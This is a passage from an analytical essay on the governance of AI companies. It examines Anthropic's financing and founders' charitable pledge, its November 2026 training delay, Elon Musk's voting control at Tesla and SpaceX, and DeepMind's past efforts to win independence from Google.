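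Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reported, though the published contracts leave out the targets. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent. The interest is normally 9 per cent a year, or about $3.8 billion if Anthropic used the whole amount. The rate rises to 13 per cent on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

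A director who wanted to hold back an important model would have to ask whether Anthropic might miss one of Google's targets and how it would then pay for its chips. The trustees' lack of shares doesn't help with that problem. Eldar and Ørberg's point about minority investors also applies to suppliers, who can have great influence over a company that constantly needs more capital. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. That is the work many people who worry about AI would most like a board to slow down.

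### Why the founders took the votes

Founders who cared above all about keeping power would have been unlikely to create the trust. In 2023 Anthropic's founders gave it the means to elect most of the board, and so eventually to dismiss any of the founders. No investor is known to have demanded this. Judged by whether leaders let other people choose the directors, they did better than Altman, who inherited OpenAI's nonprofit board and in 2024 backed a plan to end its control.

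The Class F share is evidence in the other direction. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and they took it just as the trust was due to have its full majority. A good innocent explanation is that a listed company has to expect activist investors and takeover bids, and a trust that shareholders could abolish might not have survived them for long.

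That explains why the founders would want to stop investors from abolishing the trust, but not why they and their employees should be able to overrule it themselves. Anthropic could have required the trustees' consent to every change. Its best reply is that nobody has tried such a trust at a company like this, and that trustees who answer to no one could also go badly wrong. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance account called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and it is prudent to keep a way to end an experiment. But Anthropic has given the founders much of the power to decide when this one has failed, and they would be most tempted to decide that it had if the trust tried to remove one of them.

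## The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent

At the offer price of $83, each of Anthropic's seven founders owns shares worth about $20 billion, and all seven have promised to give most of it away. The pledge is evidence about how much they want to be rich, but not about their desire for control, because the Class F share would keep them in control of the general vote.

### What the founders promised

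"All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of our wealth," Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expected AI to put many people out of work and perhaps to create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. He thought governments would have to respond with taxes, but that rich people also had an obligation to help.

Amodei gave no deadline, named no recipients and mentioned no contract. He praised the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV, for saving lives in poor countries, but did not promise money to either. Unless the founders have privately signed something, they are not legally bound to keep the pledge.

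It is also unclear whether the 80 per cent applies to the founders' wealth, as Amodei wrote, or to each founder's Anthropic equity, as Lichtenberg describes it. The two are nearly the same for a founder who owns little besides Anthropic shares, but they would differ if a founder sold some shares and invested the money elsewhere.

Anthropic and its staff have made other charitable commitments, which are easy to confuse with the founders' pledge.

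| Commitment | Who gives up the money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | The seven founders | 80% of their stakes, or about $112 billion at $83 a share |
| Employees' pledges | Individual members of staff | Shares worth billions of dollars in January 2026 |
| Matching of employees' gifts | Anthropic, and so all its shareholders | Depends on what employees give |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, and so all its shareholders | 846.8 million shares, or about $70 billion at $83 |

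The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic, so they bear only about a tenth of the cost of the last two. For the Public Benefit Fund, that is still roughly $1 billion each. They share the cost with investors who may care much less about charity.

Some of the company's giving also helps its business. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, through a scheme called Claude Corps, pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free credits to use Claude. Daniela Amodei said philanthropy was built into how the founders believe the company should be run.

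In a January essay, Dario Amodei wrote that people at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". The pledge covers only wealth, and ten months after the essay the founders took a guaranteed majority of the general vote.

### What one founder keeps

The value of each founder's stake of about 240 million shares has changed quickly since the listing. The table uses the offer price, the low of 25 November and two later closing prices, which come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) by the Chinese technology site 快科技.

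| Share price | Whole stake | 80% promised to charity | 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $19.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $17.7 billion | $14.2 billion | $3.5 billion |
| $106.45 (close on 30 November) | $25.5 billion | $20.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| $121.04 (close on 3 December) | $29.0 billion | $23.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. A founder who gave away 80 per cent at the offer price would keep more than $3.7 billion. They would lose a place near the top of the rich lists but could still buy almost anything they wanted.

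The pledge removes four-fifths of a founder's financial reason to raise the share price only if the founder places no value on the gifts. If *v* is the value the founder places on a dollar given to charity, compared with a dollar kept, the stake matters to them as much as a personal fortune of

*(20% + 80% × v) × $19.9 billion*.

If *v* is zero, this is $4 billion. It is about $16 billion for a founder who values a charitable dollar at 75 cents, and $19.9 billion for one who values it as much as a dollar kept.

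The pledge would most weaken the financial motive of the founder who cares least about charity, but that founder is also the most likely to break a promise that nobody can enforce.

A sincere pledge can still improve decisions, because it changes what a founder weighs the money against. Suppose a delay for safety would cut Anthropic's value at the offer price by 5 per cent, or $70 billion. The founders' charities would lose about $5.6 billion. A donor who wants to help strangers should accept that loss if the delay spares strangers more than $5.6 billion of harm, whereas a selfish owner would ignore the harm. But donors have to estimate both the good their gifts would do and the harm their product would cause, and they may overestimate the good and underestimate the harm because those beliefs are pleasant.

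### How often billionaires keep such promises

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give at least half their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is public but has no legal force. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, 256 individuals, couples or families had signed it by mid-2025, 57 of them Americans who joined in the first year.

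The institute's *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) examined what those first 57 had done. Fortune (2026) reported that only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half their wealth. They had given an estimated $4.76 billion, mostly to their own foundation, and had $2.93 billion left, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old*.

That finding is less damning than it sounds, because living signatories can still keep the promise in their wills, so those who have died are a better test. Fortune (2025) reported that eight of the 22 signatories who had died fulfilled their pledges, including Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died. If Anthropic's founders kept their pledges at the same rate, two or three of the seven would do so. The sample is small, though, and the founders have promised 80 per cent rather than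 50.

The institute is a progressive think tank critical of how billionaires give, and some of its criticisms matter less here. For example, almost 80 per cent of the original signatories' gifts went to their own foundations, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). Such a foundation may spend the money slowly, and the donor can often decide where it goes, but the donor can no longer spend it on houses or leave it to their children.

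Signing a pledge also seems a poor guide to who will give. George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge, yet by Forbes's count he has given away 76 per cent of his net worth. Buffett, who helped start the pledge, has given away 30 per cent, although he has given far more than Soros in dollars, over $60 billion.

Many signatories fell behind because their fortunes grew faster than they gave money away. Three-quarters of the original American signatories who are still alive remain billionaires, and as a group they have become far wealthier since signing. Anthropic's founders face an extreme version of this problem. Eighty per cent of a founder's estimated fortune was about $3 billion in January and more than $23 billion by 3 December.

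A founder could give shares instead of dollars. Irrevocably transferring 192 million shares to a foundation would fulfil the pledge on Anthropic stock at once, whatever the price did next, whereas founders who keep their shares can still change their minds. There are decent reasons to wait, such as the time it takes to choose good recipients and the risk of depressing the price by selling large blocks. The founders could deal with both by giving the shares now and letting the foundation sell them and spend the proceeds gradually.

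### The delay of November 2026

Business decisions that cost the founders money now may be better evidence than a promise about the distant future. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

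Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said he would extend the delay if necessary. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

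Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of them came from the teams that build its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that a careful, leading AI company can encourage others to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He acknowledged that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

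### Days of safety and billions in revenue

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median was only two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

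The 14-day rule could matter more. Lifland expected that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. While they waited, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

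These forecasts are poor evidence of Anthropic's motives for the decision. The company wanted six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The decision could also cost shareholders a lot even if it had little effect on the forecast.

A pessimistic shareholder could put the cost in the billions. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19 per cent in six weeks. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue in a $24.4 billion quarter would be nearly $4 billion lower. The true loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. The pause on releases may well cost more than the delay in training,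 since a finished model earns nothing from the public until customers can use it.

### Why the shares rose

Investors didn't seem worried by Amodei's announcement. The shares were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, in early trading afterwards, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). They closed about 16 per cent higher, giving each founder a paper gain of about $3.5 billion that day.

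The announcement probably explains only part of this rise, if any. The shares had already gained more than 10 per cent in the previous session, and technology stocks in general were recovering. Only a small part of Anthropic's stock trades freely, which makes its price volatile. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. A trader who believed the rumours might have bought the shares because Anthropic's technology looked stronger than expected.

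Even if investors welcomed the delay, their reaction would not show what Amodei was willing to lose. His motives depend on what he expected when he made the decision. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price only days before he announced the delay, and he could not have been sure that new shareholders would take the news well.

### Sacrifice or good business

Some of Anthropic's critics found the concessions almost insulting. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the 14-day wait was like slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needed to stop.

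Others wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have moved its computing power to their later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third thought that moving researchers to safety work was a sacrifice in itself. That move seems to be the most persuasive part of the package, because good researchers are scarce and losing them slows their former teams.

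Amodei gives the best argument that these acts may be good business. He wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes respond favorably too. In January he noted that the company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year when it publicly disagreed with the government on AI policy. If responsible conduct attracts staff and customers, a chief executive who wanted only money would choose much of it too, so by Spence's reasoning it reveals little about motives. Better security for model weights also protects the company's most valuable property.

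Anthropic had another reason to make a gesture in November. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. A six-week delay is an easy way to answer such critics if it persuades them, but it does not seem to have persuaded many.

The commercial explanation does not easily account for the timing. In October, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators in but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later it delayed a model on its own. A company managing its share price would not normally do more than it had warned investors to expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, nevertheless gave a mixed verdict on Amodei's claim to have given up revenue. He wrote that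 Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

The delay is modest evidence that the founders mean what they say. They probably gave something up by delaying, at a time when they had new shareholders to please, but they chose the length of the delay and can end it in January. Extending it would be stronger evidence, especially if OpenAI had by then released a better model and Anthropic's shares were falling.

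## Elon Musk's demand for voting control at Tesla, xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk has argued for founder control more bluntly than Anthropic's founders have, saying he does not want to build AI in a company that could easily get rid of him. He asked for about a quarter of the votes at Tesla. At SpaceX, which now owns his AI business, xAI, he has more than four-fifths of the votes, and nobody else can dismiss him.

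### A quarter of Tesla's votes

On 15 January 2024 Musk, who owned about 13 per cent of Tesla, wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 per cent of the votes. He said that share would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned" (Shah and Jin, 2024, *Musk wants 25% voting control at Tesla before fulfilling AI goal*). He added that without that share he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla.

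Musk reasoned that with 25 per cent he would still lose if twice as many shareholders voted against him, according to JobsNHire's *Elon Musk Pushing AI Advancements, Seeks 25% Voting Power* (2024). If everyone votes, his opponents would need two-thirds of the remaining shares to reach half of all votes. They would need only 57 per cent of the remaining shares if he owned 13 per cent.

Musk told investors on a call in July 2025 that he wanted enough control to avoid being "easily ousted by activist shareholders", meaning investors who buy a stake to change a company's strategy or managers (Fortune, 2025). He also accepted that his control should not prevent the board from firing him if he went "crazy".

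### Why Tesla's board had a weak hand

Much of Tesla's share price rested on hopes for its AI, as Axios' *Elon Musk threatens to pursue AI on his own* (2024) pointed out. Musk could easily carry out his threat because he had founded xAI the year before. To use invented figures, suppose Tesla would be worth $600 billion without a certain AI project and $800 billion with it, and Musk would own half of the project if he built it elsewhere.

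| Where Musk builds the project | Value of Musk's stakes | Value of the other Tesla shareholders' stakes |
|---|---|---|
| At Tesla, with 13% of the shares | $104 billion | $696 billion |
| At another company, of which he owns half | $178 billion | $522 billion |
| At Tesla, after it raises his stake to 25% | $200 billion | $600 billion |

Musk gains by leaving unless Tesla gives him more shares. Compared with him building the project at Tesla without getting more shares, the other shareholders lose $96 billion if Tesla gives him the shares and $174 billion if he leaves, so a board that cares only about those shareholders should give in.

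The board could answer that a chief executive already has a duty to pursue good opportunities for the company. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that Musk's warning might breach his duties. But to enforce those duties, the directors would have had to confront, and perhaps sue, the man many investors considered the main reason to own Tesla shares.

### The award of 2018

Musk also wrote the post while waiting for a court ruling on an earlier grant of stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Tesla had given him the options in 2018, in twelve blocks that each covered 1 per cent of the company's shares. He would earn a block when Tesla met both a market value target and a target for revenue or profit. The market value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion, and Tesla had been worth about $53 billion in March 2017. Of the votes cast by shareholders other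 than Musk and his brother, 73 per cent were in favour of the grant, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025). By January 2023 Musk had earned all twelve blocks.

This appeared to be the kind of contract Jensen and Meckling's theory recommends, because Musk got nothing from it unless other shareholders did very well, but it is hard to see why he needed another 12 per cent of Tesla to motivate him. He already owned 21.9 per cent, so if the company's value rose from $50 billion to $650 billion, he would gain about $130 billion on those shares alone, ignoring dilution.

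Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued over the award in 2018, and the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled it on 30 January 2024, fifteen days after Musk's post. The court valued the award at up to $55.8 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Case Lays Blueprint for Companies to Safeguard Executive Pay* (2024) noted that this was 250 times the median plan at comparable companies.

The court decided that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of this deal, although he owned far less than half of it. Jones Day (2024) explains that the court relied partly on his status as a "Superstar" chief executive. He had sped up and slowed down the talks as he liked. The court found no evidence that the board had bargained against him over the size of the award, and the directors had not compared it with pay at other companies in the usual way. When a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, Delaware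 courts can require the defendants to prove that the process and the price were fair, and Tesla's directors failed to prove either.

### What the courts decided about independence

Six directors had approved the award, while Musk and his brother stayed out of the vote, as Altman did from the final decision over Helion. The Court of Chancery did not think this was enough. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Compensation Award* (2024) explains that directors may lack independence if they have a "controlled mindset", even when their friendships, careers and money would not otherwise disqualify them. A director who assumes that the founder must get what he wants cannot bargain with him.

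The directors also had a financial interest in their board seats. They had earlier agreed to return pay they had received from Tesla in a $735 million settlement of shareholder claims (Petty, Albano and McKissick, 2024, *It's Not DE, It's You*).

The 73 per cent shareholder vote did not save the award either. The court found that the document Tesla sent to shareholders "inaccurately described key directors as independent" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The vote could have shifted the burden of proof to Tornetta only if shareholders had had accurate information about the directors negotiating for them.

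Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the award again, as a special committee had recommended. The committee had started with two directors, but one stepped down over possible doubts about his independence, leaving only one. This time Tesla sent shareholders the court's opinion, and a majority of the disinterested shares still backed the award. That is the best evidence for Musk's side, since these owners knew about the conflicts and wanted to pay him anyway. But they voted after he had threatened to take AI projects elsewhere and Tesla had warned them that a new pay plan could bring an accounting charge of more than $25 billion.

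The Court of Chancery refused to change its decision. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, by then worth more than $100 billion according to the law firm Katten. Tornetta received one dollar in damages. The defendants had argued that cancelling the options would be unfair after Musk had met every target, and the Supreme Court agreed that he had "fully performed" his side of the agreement.

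The Supreme Court ruled only on the remedy. According to Morris James (2026), its judges had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done wrong, so they neither approved nor overturned the findings about control and independence. Those findings remain a warning to other boards, even though they ultimately cost Musk nothing.

### The award of 2025

Tesla had meanwhile moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders approved another award, with more than three-quarters of the votes cast in favour. The award could raise Musk's ownership from 13 per cent to about 25 per cent, as *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) describes. He had asked for almost exactly this in January 2024.

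The new award also has twelve blocks, with market values that start at $2 trillion and end at $8.5 trillion. To earn each block, Musk must also meet a target for profits or products, such as delivering a million robots. At the top value, 12 per cent of Tesla would be worth about $1 trillion. The board thus made Musk earn the votes, which is better for the other shareholders than the outright grant in the invented example. None of the targets is for making Tesla's AI safe.

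Musk built AI outside Tesla without waiting for the voting control he wanted there. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest in xAI, and when SpaceX bought xAI that investment became SpaceX shares, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Tesla's shareholders have paid for a stake of less than 1 per cent in SpaceX, which now owns Musk's main AI laboratory.

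### xAI gives up its public purpose

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that its purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to publish an annual report assessing its public impact against an outside standard. Musk had chosen a similar form for OpenAI in 2017.

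In May 2024 xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation. The change became public only later, when CNBC found it in Nevada's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI over its public mission.

Dropping the status may have had little practical effect, because it binds a company so loosely. But that also makes the decision harder to explain, since keeping the status would have required little more than a yearly report from a company that meant to serve the public anyway. There may have been an ordinary reason, such as simplifying later deals. Still, xAI dropped its one formal promise to the public within about a year of making it, and nobody outside the company had a say.

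xAI bought the social media platform X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX described both mergers as transactions between companies under common control, meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each.

### Two-fifths of the shares, four-fifths of the votes

SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share, which valued it at almost $1.8 trillion. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. The table shows Musk's holdings at the listing, calculated from SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

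| Musk's holding | Number of shares | Value at $135 | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.85 billion | $115 billion | 1.3% |
| Class B that he owns outright | 3.92 billion | $529 billion | 60.9% |
| Class B that he has not yet earned | 1.30 billion | Nothing unless SpaceX meets the targets | 20.2% |
| Total | 6.07 billion | $643 billion | 82.4% |

Musk owned about 40 per cent of the company, excluding the unearned shares. He also has options to buy another 350 million Class B shares.

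Musk has far more money tied to his company's share price than the other leaders discussed so far. If a delay for safety cut SpaceX's value by 5 per cent, he would lose about $32 billion on paper. A 5 per cent fall from Anthropic's offer price would cost each of its founders about $1 billion, and Altman would lose almost nothing directly from a similar fall at OpenAI. But Musk is one of the few people who could accept such a loss without worrying about his job.

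### A salary of $54,080 and a city on Mars

SpaceX pays Musk $54,080 a year, a figure it once tied to California's minimum salary for certain employees. Like the chief executives with one-dollar salaries in Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang's study, he can afford a token salary because he owns so much stock.

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares, in fifteen blocks tied to market values from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. He earns none of them until SpaceX establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. In March the board granted him 302 million more, which replaced an award from xAI. To earn these, he needs SpaceX to reach market values of up to $6.565 trillion and build data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. He must still be working for SpaceX when it reaches the goals.

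The Mars award partly solves the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified, because it adds a second goal that is easy to check. If Musk cared only about money, he would presumably have preferred a target he might live to see. But safety has no easily checked measure, and the data-centre award gives him an incentive to build AI on an enormous scale.

Musk can vote these shares now, although he may never earn them. He would have about 78 per cent of the votes without them, so he does not need them for control today, but they would matter if he sold his other shares. Class B shares normally turn into Class A when their owner sells them. If he sold everything he owned outright, only about 1.8 billion Class B shares would remain, and the unearned ones would make up 73 per cent of them. He would have only about 45 per cent of the general vote but would still choose most of the directors. He could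 therefore give up every share he owns outright and still run the company, much as Anthropic's founders can keep their votes after giving away most of their stock.

### Who can dismiss Musk

Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares elect 51 per cent of its directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk has a majority of that vote too. Under the company's charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he has more than 90 per cent of them. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several public funds complained that he could be fired only if he voted against himself.

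SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk, which goes further than ordinary founder control. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and a founder with enough votes relies on the power to replace the directors. Musk could replace a hostile board quickly, but a board that can dismiss a founder even briefly, as OpenAI's did, can at least force a public argument about why.

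SpaceX's directors also have long ties to Musk. Antonio Gracias and Ira Ehrenpreis were two of the six Tesla directors who approved the 2018 award. Ehrenpreis is still on Tesla's board and was due to chair SpaceX's pay and nominations committee, with Gracias as a member. SpaceX counts Ehrenpreis, but not Gracias, as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Subsidiaries of xAI have agreed to pay Gracias's investment firm, Valor, about $20 billion over the life of three equipment leases. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company", so it doesn't need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent pay committee.

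### The end of the small shareholder's lawsuit

In *Forget 'TechnoKing'* (2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that Musk is removing the three most powerful checks shareholders have on a chief executive, starting with the vote. Lawsuits are also much harder to bring at SpaceX than they were at Tesla in 2018. SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders who want to sue the directors on the company's behalf to hold 3 per cent of the shares, alone or as a group, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. By comparison, the threshold for suing Anthropic's directors over the company's public purpose is $2 million.

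Valor's funds owned almost 4 per cent of SpaceX, so they could bring such a suit on their own, but a SpaceX director runs them. Shareholders who reach the threshold must sue in a specialist Texas court without a jury. Under Texas law they must then show that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. It would not be enough to show, as Tornetta did, that the directors had failed to bargain.

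The charter also lets Musk own companies that compete with SpaceX, and he need not offer it opportunities he finds elsewhere. When he threatened in 2024 to take projects away from Tesla, its board could have argued that he was breaking a duty. SpaceX's shareholders have largely given up that argument in advance. He has less reason to make such a threat at SpaceX because he owns so much of it. But SpaceX and Tesla are planning joint AI and chip projects and have not settled the financial terms. If a deal moved $1 billion of value from Tesla to SpaceX, Musk would gain about $400 million on his SpaceX shares and lose about $200 million at Tesla, where SpaceX put his stake at roughly 20 per cent in November 2025. SpaceX plans to have its audit committee review such deals.

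### Freedom to pursue a purpose, or to drop it

SpaceX says it wants to make life multiplanetary and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". Fortune (2026) reported that it lost $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026, eight times as much as a year earlier. Few fund managers would choose to pay for a city on Mars, and with enough votes they might tell the company to concentrate on selling satellite internet, but Musk's voting control lets him ignore them. Under him, SpaceX has developed reusable rockets and the world's largest satellite internet network. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* suggests that many investors may value that record more than a vote.

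Those investors also knew that Musk controlled SpaceX when they bought their shares. By Jensen and Meckling's argument, they should therefore have paid less for them, leaving the company's existing owners, Musk above all, to bear the cost of his control. This defence of his control does not apply to Tesla, whose shareholders bought into a company he did not formally control and then had to decide whether to pay him to keep building there.

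The same powers would protect Musk if he lost interest in Mars, or decided that winning the race to build AI mattered more than building it carefully. Shareholders could sell their shares but could not make him return to the stated purpose, and people harmed by xAI's models have no vote. His record at xAI is not reassuring, because he let a formal commitment to the public lapse when he could easily have kept it.

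Musk deserves some credit for being unusually candid about wanting control. He says he fears losing his position, which fits a founder who distrusts other people's judgement about AI as well as it fits one who enjoys power. He has been less consistent about how much control he needs. He wanted a majority of OpenAI in 2017, but said in 2024 that 25 per cent of Tesla was enough because other shareholders should be able to overrule him. He then led a bid for control of OpenAI in 2025 and took SpaceX public in 2026 on terms that make it impossible to overrule him.

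Part of this has a fair explanation. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and already had about 85 per cent of its votes before the listing, so he was keeping power he already held. At Tesla, he may have sought 25 per cent because he thought he couldn't get more. But the rule on dismissal does more than preserve his votes. He hardly needs it while he has a majority of the general vote, because he could replace any board that turned on him. It would become valuable if he sold most of his shares and wanted to stay in charge.

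Class B shares keep their extra votes when Musk's family members or certain trusts inherit or receive them, and SpaceX may issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. SpaceX warned investors that if Musk parted with enough of these shares, another holder could take control and change the company's direction. The share structure does not require that holder to care about Mars or AI safety.

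## Google DeepMind: founders who sold their shares and asked for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In the sale, they gave up the kind of votes that protect Musk at SpaceX. They received money and some promises about how Google would govern their work, and DeepMind then spent years seeking firmer commitments.

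### A sale with conditions

*Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026) reviews *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind after a bidding war with Musk and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, and Hassabis made $136 million, about 21 per cent of the price. DeepMind had not yet achieved anything of note, so Google was mostly paying for its researchers and what they might do later.

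Hassabis's sale is weak evidence about his motives, because a founder who cared only about money might also have gladly taken $136 million for shares in an unproven laboratory. The price looks low in hindsight, since each Anthropic founder's stake was worth roughly 150 times as much when Anthropic listed, but nobody could have counted on that in 2014.

Under the conditions of the sale, Hassabis kept the laboratory in London and was free to research more or less what he liked. Before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*. The contract reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. 9to5Google took this account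 in 2019 from a magazine profile that relied on an anonymous source.

Jensen and Meckling's reasoning implies that Google would have paid less for a company whose most valuable future product it might not control. If it did, the founders gave up some money to get the ethics board. But a buyer who expects to avoid a condition later has no reason to ask for a discount, and outsiders don't know what Google expected.

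The board members' names were secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be among them. If they were, they still had a large say over the technology they cared about most after selling their shares. That might have protected the public from Google, but the public would have had to rely on the founders' judgement instead.

### A contract with the parent company

A company that breaks a contract usually risks being sued by the other party, but after the sale Google owned DeepMind. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the agreement, Google could replace any DeepMind directors who tried to enforce it with others who would agree to change it.

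Founders who had signed in their own names could have sued, but they would have had to persuade a judge to enforce their say over a technology that did not yet exist, against the company that employed them and paid for their research. An independent body with its own right to sue would have been a stronger safeguard. OpenAI's nonprofit must at least answer to two state attorneys general.

The anonymous source told the magazine that the Ethics Board gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But DeepMind's leaders kept asking for a separate legal structure, so they seem to have considered that backing insufficient.

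### The talks that ended in 2021

Parmy Olson revealed the negotiations in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* excerpts her report. DeepMind's senior managers had been asking for more autonomy for years. Among other ideas, the founders proposed a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI.

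If DeepMind had become a true nonprofit, Google would have lost its right as owner to choose DeepMind's directors. Google could still have kept much of the commercial benefit by contract, for instance through a licence to use DeepMind's research in its products. Microsoft has similar rights to use OpenAI's models but cannot appoint OpenAI's board.

According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let it go. This goes further than the account in the *Journal*, whose sources spoke of managers who wanted more autonomy from their parent company. Both accounts could be true, since people who ask their employer for more freedom often also look for a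 way to leave in case it refuses.

Hoffman's money would not have lasted long. Georgetown University's CSET noted that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had covered hundreds of millions of dollars of DeepMind's losses over the years. If an independent DeepMind had lost $500 million a year, Hoffman's $1 billion would have run out in two years. DeepMind would then have needed other investors, who would have had their own demands.

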